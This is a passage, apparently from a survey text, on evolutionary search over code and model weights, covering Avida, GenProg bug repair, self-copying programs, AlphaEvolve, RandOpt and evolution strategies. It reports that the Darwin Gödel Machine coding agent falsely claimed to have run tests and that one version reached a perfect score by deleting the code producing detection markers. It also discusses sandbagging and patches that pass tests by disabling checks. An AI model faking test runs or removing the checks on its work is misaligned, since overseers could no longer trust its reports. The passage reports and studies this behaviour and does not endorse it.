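The programming language mattered as much as the rewards. *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (Ofria, Adami and Collier, 2002) describes earlier experiments with self-copying programs in redcode, a language that resembles ordinary machine code, which could not survive even tiny rates of copying error. When Ofria and colleagues ran a version of redcode inside Avida, more than 99.7% of the mutations that affected working code were harmful, and nearly all the rest were neutral. In 100 trials of at least 2,000 generations each, no beneficial mutations occurred after the first 70 generations.

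A redcode instruction has arguments, which are numbers that specify where to find data or which instruction to run next. The arguments must fit the instruction, and changing each at random rarely produces a sensible combination. Avida instructions have no arguments, so the computer can always run them, whatever their order.

Jumps are another weak point of ordinary machine code. If an instruction sends the computer to line 12 and a copying error inserts a new instruction at line 5, everything after the insertion moves down by one line and the jump leads to the wrong place. Avida marks places with labels instead of line numbers. The labels are made from three instructions, nop-A, nop-B and nop-C, that do nothing themselves. Each matches the next in the alphabet, and C matches A, so a jump followed by nop-A and nop-B sends the computer to the next place where nop-B and nop-C appear together.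 An insertion elsewhere moves the label along with the code it marks, so the jump still works.

Avida also prevents programs from overwriting one another. Without this protection, one broken program could damage hundreds of others before it disappeared.

Ofria and colleagues tested these choices by building several versions of the language. Without the labels, programs adapted poorly and rarely changed length. Adding an instruction that returns the program's length gave evolution an early advantage, because programs could grow or shrink and still copy the right number of instructions. Tripling the number of instructions in the language to 84, without adding new functions, slowed adaptation.

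Only 0.5% of the possible single mutations to Avida's hand-written starting program were harmless, which is hardly better than redcode, although the two figures were counted in slightly different ways. The share of harmless mutations rose as the programs evolved, partly because they accumulated instructions that did nothing. Selection was therefore partly responsible for the programs' tolerance of mutation, and the language mainly helped by letting selection get started.

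This also helps explain why redcode is fragile even though roughly a third of random edits to real software were found to be neutral, because the software edits kept each instruction with its arguments.

### GenProg and the repair of real bugs

Researchers have also applied mutation and selection to ordinary software. The best-known system is GenProg, which searches for patches (sets of edits that repair a bug). Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012), in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, tried it on 105 bugs in eight widely used C programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters. Together the programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests.

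GenProg starts with a bug that makes at least one test fail. It creates a population of random patches, each of which deletes a statement, inserts a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replaces one statement with another. It scores each patched program by the tests it passes, counting double any test that the original program failed. Patches with better scores are more likely to survive, exchange edits and mutate again. The search ends when a patched program passes every test or when time runs out.

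GenProg picks its edits at random, within some limits. It is ten times as likely to change a statement that runs only in failing tests as one that also runs in passing tests. It inserts only code whose variables exist at the new location, mainly to avoid programs that don't compile.

Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg repaired 55 of the 105 bugs, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time. If that were right, random edits with selection would have fixed about half of a large sample of real bugs, without a programmer having to design a series of easier tasks.

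It was not right. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches and reran the tests, this time comparing the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones. They also examined RSRepair, which makes similar edits but searches at random instead of building on the better patches. Its developers had tried it on only 24 of the bugs.

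| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |

Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 passed the tests and only five were correct. Qi and colleagues wrote a new test for each patch that passed but was wrong, so anyone can check their judgments. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes the developers had made to what the software did.

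Many of the wrong patches passed because the software that ran the tests was faulty. For libtiff, a set of programs for handling images, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program had finished without reporting an error and did not check the image. For PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it using the patched version. A patch could break PHP badly enough to crash the test script and still be recorded as a success.

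### How a weak test rewards damage

Most of the 110 patches that did pass were also wrong, so correct test software would not have been enough. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of them amounted to a single deletion or an instruction to exit a piece of code early.

A simple example shows why deleting code so often passes the tests. Suppose a bank's program should refuse a withdrawal larger than the balance, but by mistake also refuses one exactly equal to it. One test withdraws the whole balance and fails, and no test tries to withdraw more. The proper repair is to correct the comparison, but deleting the check also makes every test pass. There are many more ways to disable the check than to correct it, so a random search will usually disable it first.

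Several real patches did this. In libtiff, GenProg removed a faulty check on the size of a number, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine. A patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. The developers' tests had been good enough for human programmers, who knew what the programs were for and weren't trying to pass the tests by any available means.

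Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function stop early. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, and correct patches for three, so removing functionality was occasionally the right repair. Kali did at least as well as a system that could also insert and recombine code.

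Better tests eliminated the incorrect patches but did not help GenProg find correct ones. When the researchers fixed the test software, added their new tests and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, it produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added tests to catch those too, GenProg produced no patches.

Part of the problem was the choice of edits. A later repair system could make correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have made only three of those patches. The scoring was also a problem. Most of the bugs made only one test fail, so a partial repair scored no higher than no repair. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU had the same problem. Without scores for partial progress, selection could do little to guide the search, and RSRepair's purely random search reportedly found patches faster than GenProg did.

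GenProg's random edits sometimes improved real software, producing correct patches for two of the 105 cases. The re-examination shows that a program's test score can also rise because an edit damaged it, and that selection will find such damage whenever it is easier to reach than a real improvement.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Avida's populations began with a program a person had written, and GenProg's began with software that people had developed over years. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random symbols and set no task.

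They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In their main language, BFF, ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions. These move two pointers along the string, change or copy a byte, or repeat a section. Most other values do nothing. The computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result and separates the halves. Since the instructions act on the same string that holds them, programs can overwrite themselves and each other.

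Nobody scores the programs, but when one copies itself over its partner, there are two of it, and soon many. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Later versions sometimes displaced earlier ones. In a similar experiment with the machine code of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s, the first successful programs copied themselves piece by piece. Programs that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory usually replaced them.

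The researchers also introduced random mutations, at a rate of 0.024%, but takeovers were about as common without them. They concluded that the takeovers resulted mainly from the programs' changes to one another. Few takeovers could have come from programs present at the start, since only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers planted a working self-copier.

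*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, has largely overturned that conclusion. In the first study, the researchers could detect self-copying programs only after these programs had taken over. *BFF* introduced a test that recognises a single self-copier by running a program repeatedly next to random partners and checking whether most of its bytes reappear in the right places. The researchers then counted how many programs each method had to examine, on average, before it found the first self-copier.

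| Source of the programs | Programs examined |
|---|---|
| Programs that interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

So interaction did about six times better than plain random strings at producing a first self-copier, but worse than random strings with a better mix of symbols. The first self-copier could appear without interaction, but it needed interaction to spread.

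These better mixes contain human knowledge, and random change was efficient only after people had chosen which changes would be common. For example, the researchers included the value 64 because it helps set the two pointers exactly one program apart, which makes copying much easier. The mixes' advantage shrinks when the computer changes a few bytes at a time instead of drawing whole new programs. With one byte in 200 changing at each step, the best mix needed 1.9 million programs and the plain one needed 950 million.

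Even 29 million is low. Finding a particular three-byte sequence by chance takes about 17 million tries, so a self-copying program in BFF is nearly as easy to find. Schützenberger's expectation that random code "just jams" does not hold in a language where most symbols are harmless and a few instructions are enough for a useful loop.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and uses the result to choose the next instruction. The shortest self-copying program they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. No self-copier appeared by chance in either version after billions of runs, although the ones they planted often took over. A particular sequence of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10<sup>60</sup> random tries. Many different sequences might work, but apparently far too few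 for one to appear in billions of runs.

Self-copying is a new ability that no one designed into these programs, and in most runs none of the original strings had it. It is unusual because it needs little code and because programs that have it spread without any outside selection. Being able to sort a list, by contrast, would not have helped a program spread in this soup.

### When a language model proposes the edits

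In 2025 several groups kept the cycle of editing, testing and selecting but replaced the random edits with suggestions from a language model. In AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, the model receives earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes to the code. The system automatically runs and scores each new program and stores the good ones for later prompts. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 procedure, needs 49. AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

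The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in the same year, applies the cycle to the code of a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The agent rewrites parts of itself, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model's weights stayed the same, so the gain came from changes to the program around it, such as better editing tools. The system also kept weaker versions as possible starting points. Some ancestors of the best version had scored worse than their predecessors, much as in Avida.

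These edits are not random in Wagner's sense. The software samples the model's text at random, but the model was trained on an enormous amount of human code, and its prompt includes the program, the task and often the earlier scores. The model is therefore far more likely to produce an edit that will probably compile and do something relevant than a random string or a statement copied from an arbitrary place. It can also supply a technique that appears nowhere in the program, whereas GenProg took its new code from the program it was repairing.

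A success of this kind is weak evidence of what random change can do, because much of the information about how to perform the task may come from the model. In Avida, the information about how to perform EQU could come only from the rewards.

Weak tests remain a problem even with better proposals. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent sometimes claimed to have run tests when it had not, and they asked it to correct this. They detected false claims using special markers in the agent's records. One version of the agent earned a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers.

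## Keeping the best of many random weight changes

Avida and GenProg searched among altered versions of a program. The simplest such search for a neural network is to make many randomly altered copies, test them all and keep the best. This is hopeless for a large network with random starting weights, because the chance of guessing useful values for a billion weights at once is negligible. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) report that it works surprisingly well on large language models after their main training.

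They argue that this happens because a large trained model is surrounded in weight space by a dense "thicket" of slightly different models, many of them better than the original at some task, so a random change often produces one. Other researchers have since reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation.

### How often a random change helps

Gan and Isola define solution density as the chance that a random change raises a model's score by at least some margin m:

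δ(m) = P[ s(θ + σε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here s is the score on a task, and θ, σ and ε mean the same as in the formulas for the loss. If a model scores 60% and 40 of 500 altered copies score 65% or more, the estimated density for a margin of five points is 8%.

They measured the density at a noise scale of 0.005 in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. It rose with model size at every margin they tried. With a margin of zero, which also counts copies that only equal the original, the smallest and largest models gave these results for 500 copies each:

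| Task | 0.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) | 8% | 60% |

Part of this rise probably reflects how well the models tolerate noise. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had no clear basin in Chen and colleagues' tests, so noise of 0.005 may be too strong for it, and weaker noise would probably produce more improvements.

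The figures of 60% and 64% need a different explanation. In the formula for smooth losses, the chance of an improvement stays below one half as long as the average curvature is positive. Ties may account for some of the excess. Otherwise, the original model must sit in a dip, where most weight changes improve the score, and Gan and Isola describe the large models as lying in an "accuracy valley". Such a dip is possible because training minimised the average error over a wide variety of text, not the error on these two tasks. The dip could also have a trivial cause, such as an awkward habit in how the model writes answers, which almost any weight change would weaken.

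### Specialists or lucky copies

Gan and Isola also tested whether the altered copies that did well on one task did well on others. They scored 500 copies of each model on seven tasks: four kinds of mathematics, writing short Python programs, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They calculated the correlation between the copies' rankings for each pair of tasks and subtracted the average correlation from 1. The result is 0 if the copies rank the same way on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

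This number rose with model size. They conclude that the copies are specialists, which improve on one task and get worse on others.

The rankings would also be unrelated if all the copies were equally good and their scores differed only by luck. A consistent trade-off between tasks would push the number above 1, towards its maximum of about 1.17 for seven tasks. A better check is to give the same copies new questions from the same task, because a real specialist in mathematics should stay near the top, while a lucky copy should fall back towards the average.

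### A small network with three outcomes

To find out where thickets come from, Gan and Isola studied a much simpler case. They trained a small network to predict the next value of a curve from the values just before it. The network can continue a curve from its opening section by feeding each prediction back in as input. They then made 1,000 random changes to the network's weights, with a noise scale of 0.002, and tested how well the altered copies continued a straight line.

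The outcome depended on the training:

- Without any training, small changes had almost no effect on the output. Larger changes produced varied curves, but none that followed the line.
- After training on a mixture of waves, straight lines, S-shaped curves and other types, the altered copies continued the same opening in many different ways, and some followed the line closely. This is the thicket.
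- After training on straight lines alone, the original network was already almost perfect, so random changes had nothing to improve.

In the mixed case, a short opening could belong to more than one type of curve, and a random change can make the network more likely to draw one of them. Copies chosen because they did well on one type also did better on new curves of that type, so the gain was more than luck. But the network had already learned to draw straight lines in training, and the random changes only made some copies more likely to draw them.

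Gan and Isola suggest that varied training data may produce thickets in language models too, but they leave the question open.

### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned these observations into a method called RandOpt. In their main experiments it works as follows:

1. The computer draws 5,000 lists of random numbers, one number per weight, and multiplies each list by a noise scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
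2. It adds each list to the original weights, which gives 5,000 altered copies of the model.
3. It tests every copy on the same 200 training questions.
4. It keeps the 50 copies with the highest scores.
5. For each new question, it runs all 50 copies and returns the most common answer.

The computer doesn't have to store thousands of models, because it can recreate each list of random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed. The copies don't depend on one another, so many machines can test them at once. On a cluster of 200 Nvidia GH200 chips, a search through 2,000 copies took 3.2 minutes and brought a model with 7 billion weights to 70% on Countdown. But answering each later question takes 50 times as much computation.

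Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 provides at most about 400 bits of information about the task. That is more than the 12.3 bits from choosing a single copy, but far too little to teach a model much that it does not already know.

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with three established methods, using the same amount of training compute for each. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the software calculates how to change the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Evolution strategies (ES) average many random changes, counting higher-scoring changes more heavily, and repeat this over many rounds. The table gives the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI.

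| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 75.6% |
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.6% | 63.1% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 73.7% | 62.0% |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 28.7% | 28.0% | 27.9% | 33.1% | 35.4% | 44.7% |
| MBPP (Python programs) | 65.9% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
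| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 64.0% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 64.5% | 66.0% |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% | 46.3% |

RandOpt scored higher than PPO, GRPO and ES in 26 of the 42 combinations of six models and seven tasks. It did worst with the version of OLMo that had only been through its main training. There it came first on only one task and scored 40.5% on Python programs, compared with 61.8% for ES. On a model that answers questions about pictures, it raised accuracy from 56.6% to 69.0%.

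These comparisons give RandOpt an advantage, because 50 copies vote on each of its answers while the other methods answer once. When ES also had 50 votes, it beat RandOpt in 26 of the 42 combinations and tied in one. Gan and Isola use RandOpt to argue that a model is easy to improve once its main training has gone far enough. They do not claim that RandOpt is the better method.

The method depends heavily on that training. It failed on GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion weights, and gave only a small gain on Countdown for the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model. The gains grew quickly from about 1.5 billion weights. Networks with no training stayed near zero at every size. The gains levelled off among larger models, and testing more copies brought diminishing returns. Gan and Isola leave open whether random guessing can take a model far beyond its original abilities.

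### What a single copy achieves

Voting can raise a score even if no voter is better than the original model. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If the same unchanged model answers 50 times, it will give the right answer about 20 times and each wrong one about five times, so the right answer wins the vote more than 99% of the time.

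The best copy alone shows what the random changes contribute without voting. Gan and Isola found that it clearly beat the original Qwen2.5-1.5B on four mathematics tests but did much worse than 50 copies voting together.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, measured this more carefully on Countdown with the OLMo model. The best copy scored 11 points above the original on the 200 questions used to select it, but only 2.4 points above it on other questions.

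Selection bias would produce this kind of drop. If 5,000 copies are equally good and luck alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score will be about 11 points above the average. A larger selection set would reduce this bias, because the spread due to luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, but testing 5,000 copies on it would take more computation.

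Dufour and colleagues also compared selected copies with unselected ones. On 200 held-out Countdown questions, the original scored 67.7%, the unselected copies averaged 69.4% and the selected copies averaged 69.7%. Selection therefore added about 0.3 points per copy.

This undermines the idea that, on this task, the search found 50 models that were each much better than the original. It doesn't invalidate RandOpt's published scores, because those come from test questions that nobody used for selection.

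A single model can also achieve most of the gain from the 50 copies. Gan and Isola had the selected copies write 25,000 solutions, then fine-tuned the original model on the harder examples among them. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the copies reached by voting. However, ordinary gradient training produced the new weights, and the random changes only helped to supply the training examples.

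### Answer format and correct reasoning

A benchmark score can depend on answer format as well as skill. On GSM8K, the model was told to put its final answer after four hash signs, and a strict checker marks a correct number as wrong if it appears anywhere else. Gan and Isola therefore checked where RandOpt's gains on 1,319 GSM8K questions came from, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 50 copies chosen from 3,000.

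| Result for the 50 voting copies | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Newly counted as correct because the format was fixed | 19.0% |
| Wrong before, now correct | 12.3% |
| Correct before, now wrong | 0.7% |
| Total correct | 86.7% |

So for about three-fifths of the newly credited answers, the original model had already found the solution but presented it badly. GRPO's gains also came partly from better formatting and partly from newly correct answers.

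These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56% under the strict check. In the main comparison, Gan and Isola report 79.8% on GSM8K for the same model and 87.1% for RandOpt. The two sets of results must come from different grading or settings, so the 19.0 points can't be read as a share of the seven-point gain in the main comparison.

The 12.3% is more interesting because it amounts to about 160 problems that the original model got wrong on its ordinary attempt. The original might still be able to solve them if given more attempts. The altered copies had 50 attempts between them, and voting among ordinary samples from an unchanged model can also correct many wrong answers.

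Gan and Isola give an extreme example of a shallow gain in another type of network. They randomly altered Stable Diffusion XL, which makes pictures from text, and kept the copies whose pictures scored highest for blueness. The selected copies did make bluer pictures, but this would not count as a new artistic skill.

They also considered whether their language models had been underperforming on purpose, since Tice and colleagues had raised the scores of such models by adding noise. They reject this for three reasons:

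- RandOpt improved the OLMo model that had only been through its main training, raising it from 9.8% to 30.2% on Countdown. Its training data and methods are public and include nothing that would teach it to underperform.
- It improved small models, which are less likely to underperform strategically. They say that the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 39.9% to 61.2% on GSM8K, though in their table the higher figure belongs to ES with voting, and RandOpt reached 54.1%.
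- It scored higher than voting among ordinary samples from the unchanged model, which should have recovered any answers that the model knew but gave only occasionally.

OLMo provides convincing evidence against deliberate underperformance, but it does not exclude an accidental obstacle, such as a bad formatting habit, as Gan and Isola acknowledge. Their third reason failed a closer test.

### The same gains with frozen weights

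Dufour and colleagues first repeated the original experiment with its authors' code. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, their final scores were within 3.7 points of the published ones on six tasks and 6.8 points higher on Countdown, so the gains are real. The researchers then looked for the smallest intervention that would still produce them.

They first changed less of the network. A language model processes text through a stack of similar blocks, and random changes to any one block recovered much of the gain on Countdown. In the first block, they could change just one component and still recover at least 85% of the gain. This makes it unlikely that the gain depends on rare combinations of weights across the whole model.

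Next, Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and altered the model's scores instead. At each step, a language model gives every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each "copy", they drew one random number per vocabulary item and added it to that item's score, using the same numbers at every step and for every question. The software always picked the item with the highest total.

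Adding 1 to an item's score multiplies its odds against any other item by about 2.7. The random numbers rarely change the model's choice when one continuation scores far above the rest, but they can when two have nearly equal scores. One copy might begin a solution with an equation and another with a sentence, and the two may then take different routes to an answer. The rest of the method follows RandOpt, which tests many copies on 200 questions, keeps the best 50 and takes a vote among them.

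The next table shows some of the results for the OLMo model. "Average of selected copies" means a single model whose weights are the average of the 50 selected sets.

| Method | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 66.6% | 87.5% | 63.3% |
| Average of selected copies, one answer | 68.4% | 87.6% | 62.0% |
| 50 copies with altered weights, voting | 91.7% | 89.8% | 80.7% |
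| 50 copies with altered output scores, voting | 90.7% | 91.9% | 81.3% |
| 50 ordinary samples from the original, voting | 92.1% | 89.4% | 77.7% |

Altering the output scores worked about as well as altering the weights, even though it used 1,000 copies instead of 5,000. In a stricter comparison, which used equal numbers of copies and the original study's questions and settings, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Altering the output scores did better in three of the remaining six and worse in the other three.

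A fixed list of preferences for some words over others contains no arithmetic. If such a list can produce the same gain as altered weights, the gain is possible without the network getting better at mathematics.

The last row of the table counts just as much against the idea of hidden experts. Ordinary sampling and voting, with no random changes to the weights or scores and no selection, raised the original model from 66.6% to 92.1% on Countdown. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with the same model. The gap between the two voting results is far too large to be chance. It probably comes from the sampling settings, since voting corrects few errors when the samples are nearly identical. The third argument against deliberate underperformance relied on the lower figure.

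Selection did matter for weaker models. On Countdown, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 12.5%. Voting raised this to 24.9% with ordinary samples, 33.2% with selected copies that had altered weights, and 40.4% with selected copies that had altered output scores. A model that is usually wrong gains less from voting, so it helps to remove the worst copies first.

Selection sometimes favored changes that raised the score without teaching the model the task. In the chemistry test, the model must choose one of ten classes of reaction, and always naming the most common class scores 31.9%. Both methods raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 6.3% to exactly 31.9%, but the model had not learned any chemistry. This resembles the patches that passed GenProg's tests by deleting a check.

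### Why averaging the copies gained so little

The averaged model in the table gained less than two points on Countdown. If the selected changes had shared a useful direction, averaging them should have kept that direction and cancelled the rest.

Averaging 50 unrelated random changes leaves the weights close to where they started, because the typical change to each weight shrinks by a factor of √50, or about seven. Dufour and colleagues looked for a common direction among the top 50 changes and found that they were no more alike than random pairs. Copies halfway between two selected copies scored the same as those two, but this was also true of unselected copies.

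This result applies to one round of selection on 200 questions, where luck determined much of the ranking. A method that combines far more measurements could still use a common direction too weak to detect among 50 copies.

### What the reanalysis leaves open

Dufour and colleagues show that the gains from RandOpt can arise without useful structure around the trained weights, but they say their results do not rule out such structure. Their language models had at most 7 billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the highest densities of nearby experts at 32 billion. Larger models might therefore still have nearby experts that altering output scores cannot reproduce.

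Two methods can also reach the same score in different ways, so Dufour and colleagues tested whether altered weights act through the output scores. They used the slope of each output score with respect to the weights to predict which word choices a weight change would alter. Where the choice changed, the prediction gave the right new word in 89.7% of cases at a noise scale of 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. The simple account therefore fits the weakest noise in RandOpt well, but fits much less well at 0.005, where Gan and Isola measured solution density.

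In nine of 12 model-task pairs, using both kinds of change was no better than using the more successful one alone. If the two worked differently, combining them might have added to the gain.

A test on images also found no sign of nearby experts. Dufour and colleagues randomly changed the weights of DINOv3, an image network with 6.7 billion weights, and fitted a new classifier to each copy. This raised accuracy on the hardest groups of images by at most one point. Adjusting the scores for each class, with the network unchanged, raised it by five or six points. Much of that gain came from correcting how often the classifier chose each class, so it again reflected better calibration rather than better vision.

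### Retesting the selected copies

To find out whether nearby experts exist, a researcher has to test individual copies on held-out questions. Whether voting needs those experts is a separate question.

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) made 300 random weight changes to each of 18 models from seven families, using several noise scales. For each model, they kept the 20 changed copies that scored highest on GSM8K questions and retested them on different questions. In 12 of the 18 models, at least one of the 20 copies still beat the original. On average, four of the 20 did.

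Four out of five apparent experts failed the retest, which confirms how misleading a selection score can be. The remaining copies are stronger evidence if their advantage was large. If any improvement counted, a copy exactly as good as the original would pass almost half the time by luck. But most random changes may do slight harm, and then there could be a few real improvements among many failures. Testing the survivors a third time would help separate these possibilities.

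Gröger and colleagues then ran the same search for nine specific behaviours, including answering in French, writing like a pirate, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. They found experts for at least one of these behaviours in only eight of the 18 models.

They argue that a random change succeeds when it happens to push a model into a region where it shows the behaviour. For each behaviour, they had already trained a small correction to the model's internal activations. They estimated the size of the region by rotating and rescaling this correction until it produced only half the original gain. A badly aimed push can still land in a large region, so random search should find behaviours with large regions more often.

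The results fit this account moderately well. Among the eight models, the correlation between the size of the region and the share of experts was 0.43. The search found no experts in the quarter of cases with the smallest regions, but found experts in 17% of cases in the quarter with the largest. The three behaviours with the narrowest regions had no expert in any model. Random changes to these models brought out only some behaviours, usually the ones that were easiest to bring out with a deliberate change.

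In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Lžičař asked whether experts are easy to find even if they are common. He compared a search among unrestricted random changes with a search confined to a few directions within an eight-dimensional space. He gave both searches the same total number of tests and chose each winner before using the final test questions.

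On four sets of Countdown problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the restricted search won on two and lost on two. Choosing the winner by its score on the final test gave better results, but that isn't possible in practice because it requires the answers in advance. A high density of good copies helps little if they can't be identified with a small test. Lžičař concludes that neither approach has a general advantage and that the outcome depends heavily on how the winner is chosen.

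### Flat scores and large gains

When Chen and colleagues measured basins, Qwen2.5-7B kept a mathematics score of 84% up to a noise scale of 0.0015, which is within the range that RandOpt uses. Large gains from random changes seem at first to contradict these measurements.

A model's score can stay the same while the questions it gets right change. Suppose that on a three-question test, one copy answers questions 1 and 2 correctly, another answers 2 and 3, and a third answers 1 and 3. Each copy scores 67%, but on each question two of the three copies are right, so a majority vote scores 100%. The Countdown results look similar, with individual copies at 69% or 70% and a vote above 90%.

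Chen and colleagues also drew each curve from a single random direction, while RandOpt takes the best of thousands of directions. A few copies could be several points better than the rest without appearing on such a curve. The retests suggest that these copies are fewer and weaker than their selection scores imply.

Gan and Isola add that the error can be flat on average but steep on particular tasks, because a change can lower the error on mathematics and raise it on chemistry by the same amount.

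None of this explains why two results at a noise scale of 0.005 conflict. Chen and colleagues found that the programming score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88% to 45%, while Gan and Isola found that most copies of the 32-billion-weight model were at least as good at mathematics as the original. The larger model's basin is nearly twice as wide, and mathematics may be less fragile than programming, but these differences are probably not enough to explain the conflict. Testing the same model on the same tasks with both methods would show whether the densities at 0.005 are reliable.

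## Averaging many harmful weight changes into a useful one

RandOpt keeps only the best of its altered copies, whereas evolution strategies (ES) use the scores of every copy, including the worst, to calculate new weights. ES then repeat the process from those weights, often for hundreds of rounds.

### The update step by step

In the version now common for language models, one round of ES works as follows:

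1. The computer draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε<sub>N</sub>, with one number per weight.
2. It multiplies each list by the noise scale σ and adds it to the current weights, called the parent. This gives N altered copies.
3. It tests all the copies on the same questions.
4. It turns each copy's score into a z-score, Zᵢ, by subtracting the copies' average score and dividing by their standard deviation.
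5. It multiplies each random list by its z-score, averages the results, and adds a multiple of this average to the parent's weights.

The change to the parent is therefore

Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where α is the step size. The parent moves towards the random changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below it. The computer then discards all the copies.

For example, take a network with two weights, x and y, both starting at 0, and a score of 60 + 2x − 5x² − 5y². A small increase in x helps, and any change to y does harm. Suppose that σ = 1 and the computer draws these three lists:

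| Copy | Random numbers (x, y) | Score | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 52 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 48 | −0.71 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | 48 | −0.71 |

All three copies score lower than the parent, which scores 60, and replacing the parent with the best copy would lower the score by 8 points. With α = 0.1, the formula instead raises x by 0.094 and y by 0.047, which brings the parent's score to 60.13. The change in y happened by chance and lowers the score slightly, but the change in x raises it by more.

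### From one copy to ten thousand

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Ingo Rechenberg, whose 1965 strategy kept the better of one parent and one altered copy. That procedure makes progress only when a copy beats the parent. Later versions replaced this choice with a weighted sum of all the copies.

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used such a sum to train deep networks for control tasks and video games, and got results comparable to those of reinforcement learning. They needed about 10,000 copies per round. The same year, researchers at Uber found that ES with enough copies could approach the results of ordinary gradient training in a network with about three million weights. Another Uber team evolved networks of up to about four million weights by mutation and selection alone.

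In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues at Uber explained why this kind of search rarely worked on large networks. A random change to thousands or millions of weights at once will probably break something the network already does, and the damage hides any benefit from changing individual weights. They therefore changed a weight less if the network's output was more sensitive to it.

### Thirty copies of a language model

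Few researchers expected ES to work on networks with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tried it with only 30 copies per round and no adjustment for sensitive weights. They tuned seven models on Countdown with ES, PPO and GRPO, giving each method the same number of training evaluations. The table shows five of the models, with the better of two GRPO settings for each.

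| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES outperformed the other methods on every model, even though Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every ES run and tuned them separately for each run of the other methods.

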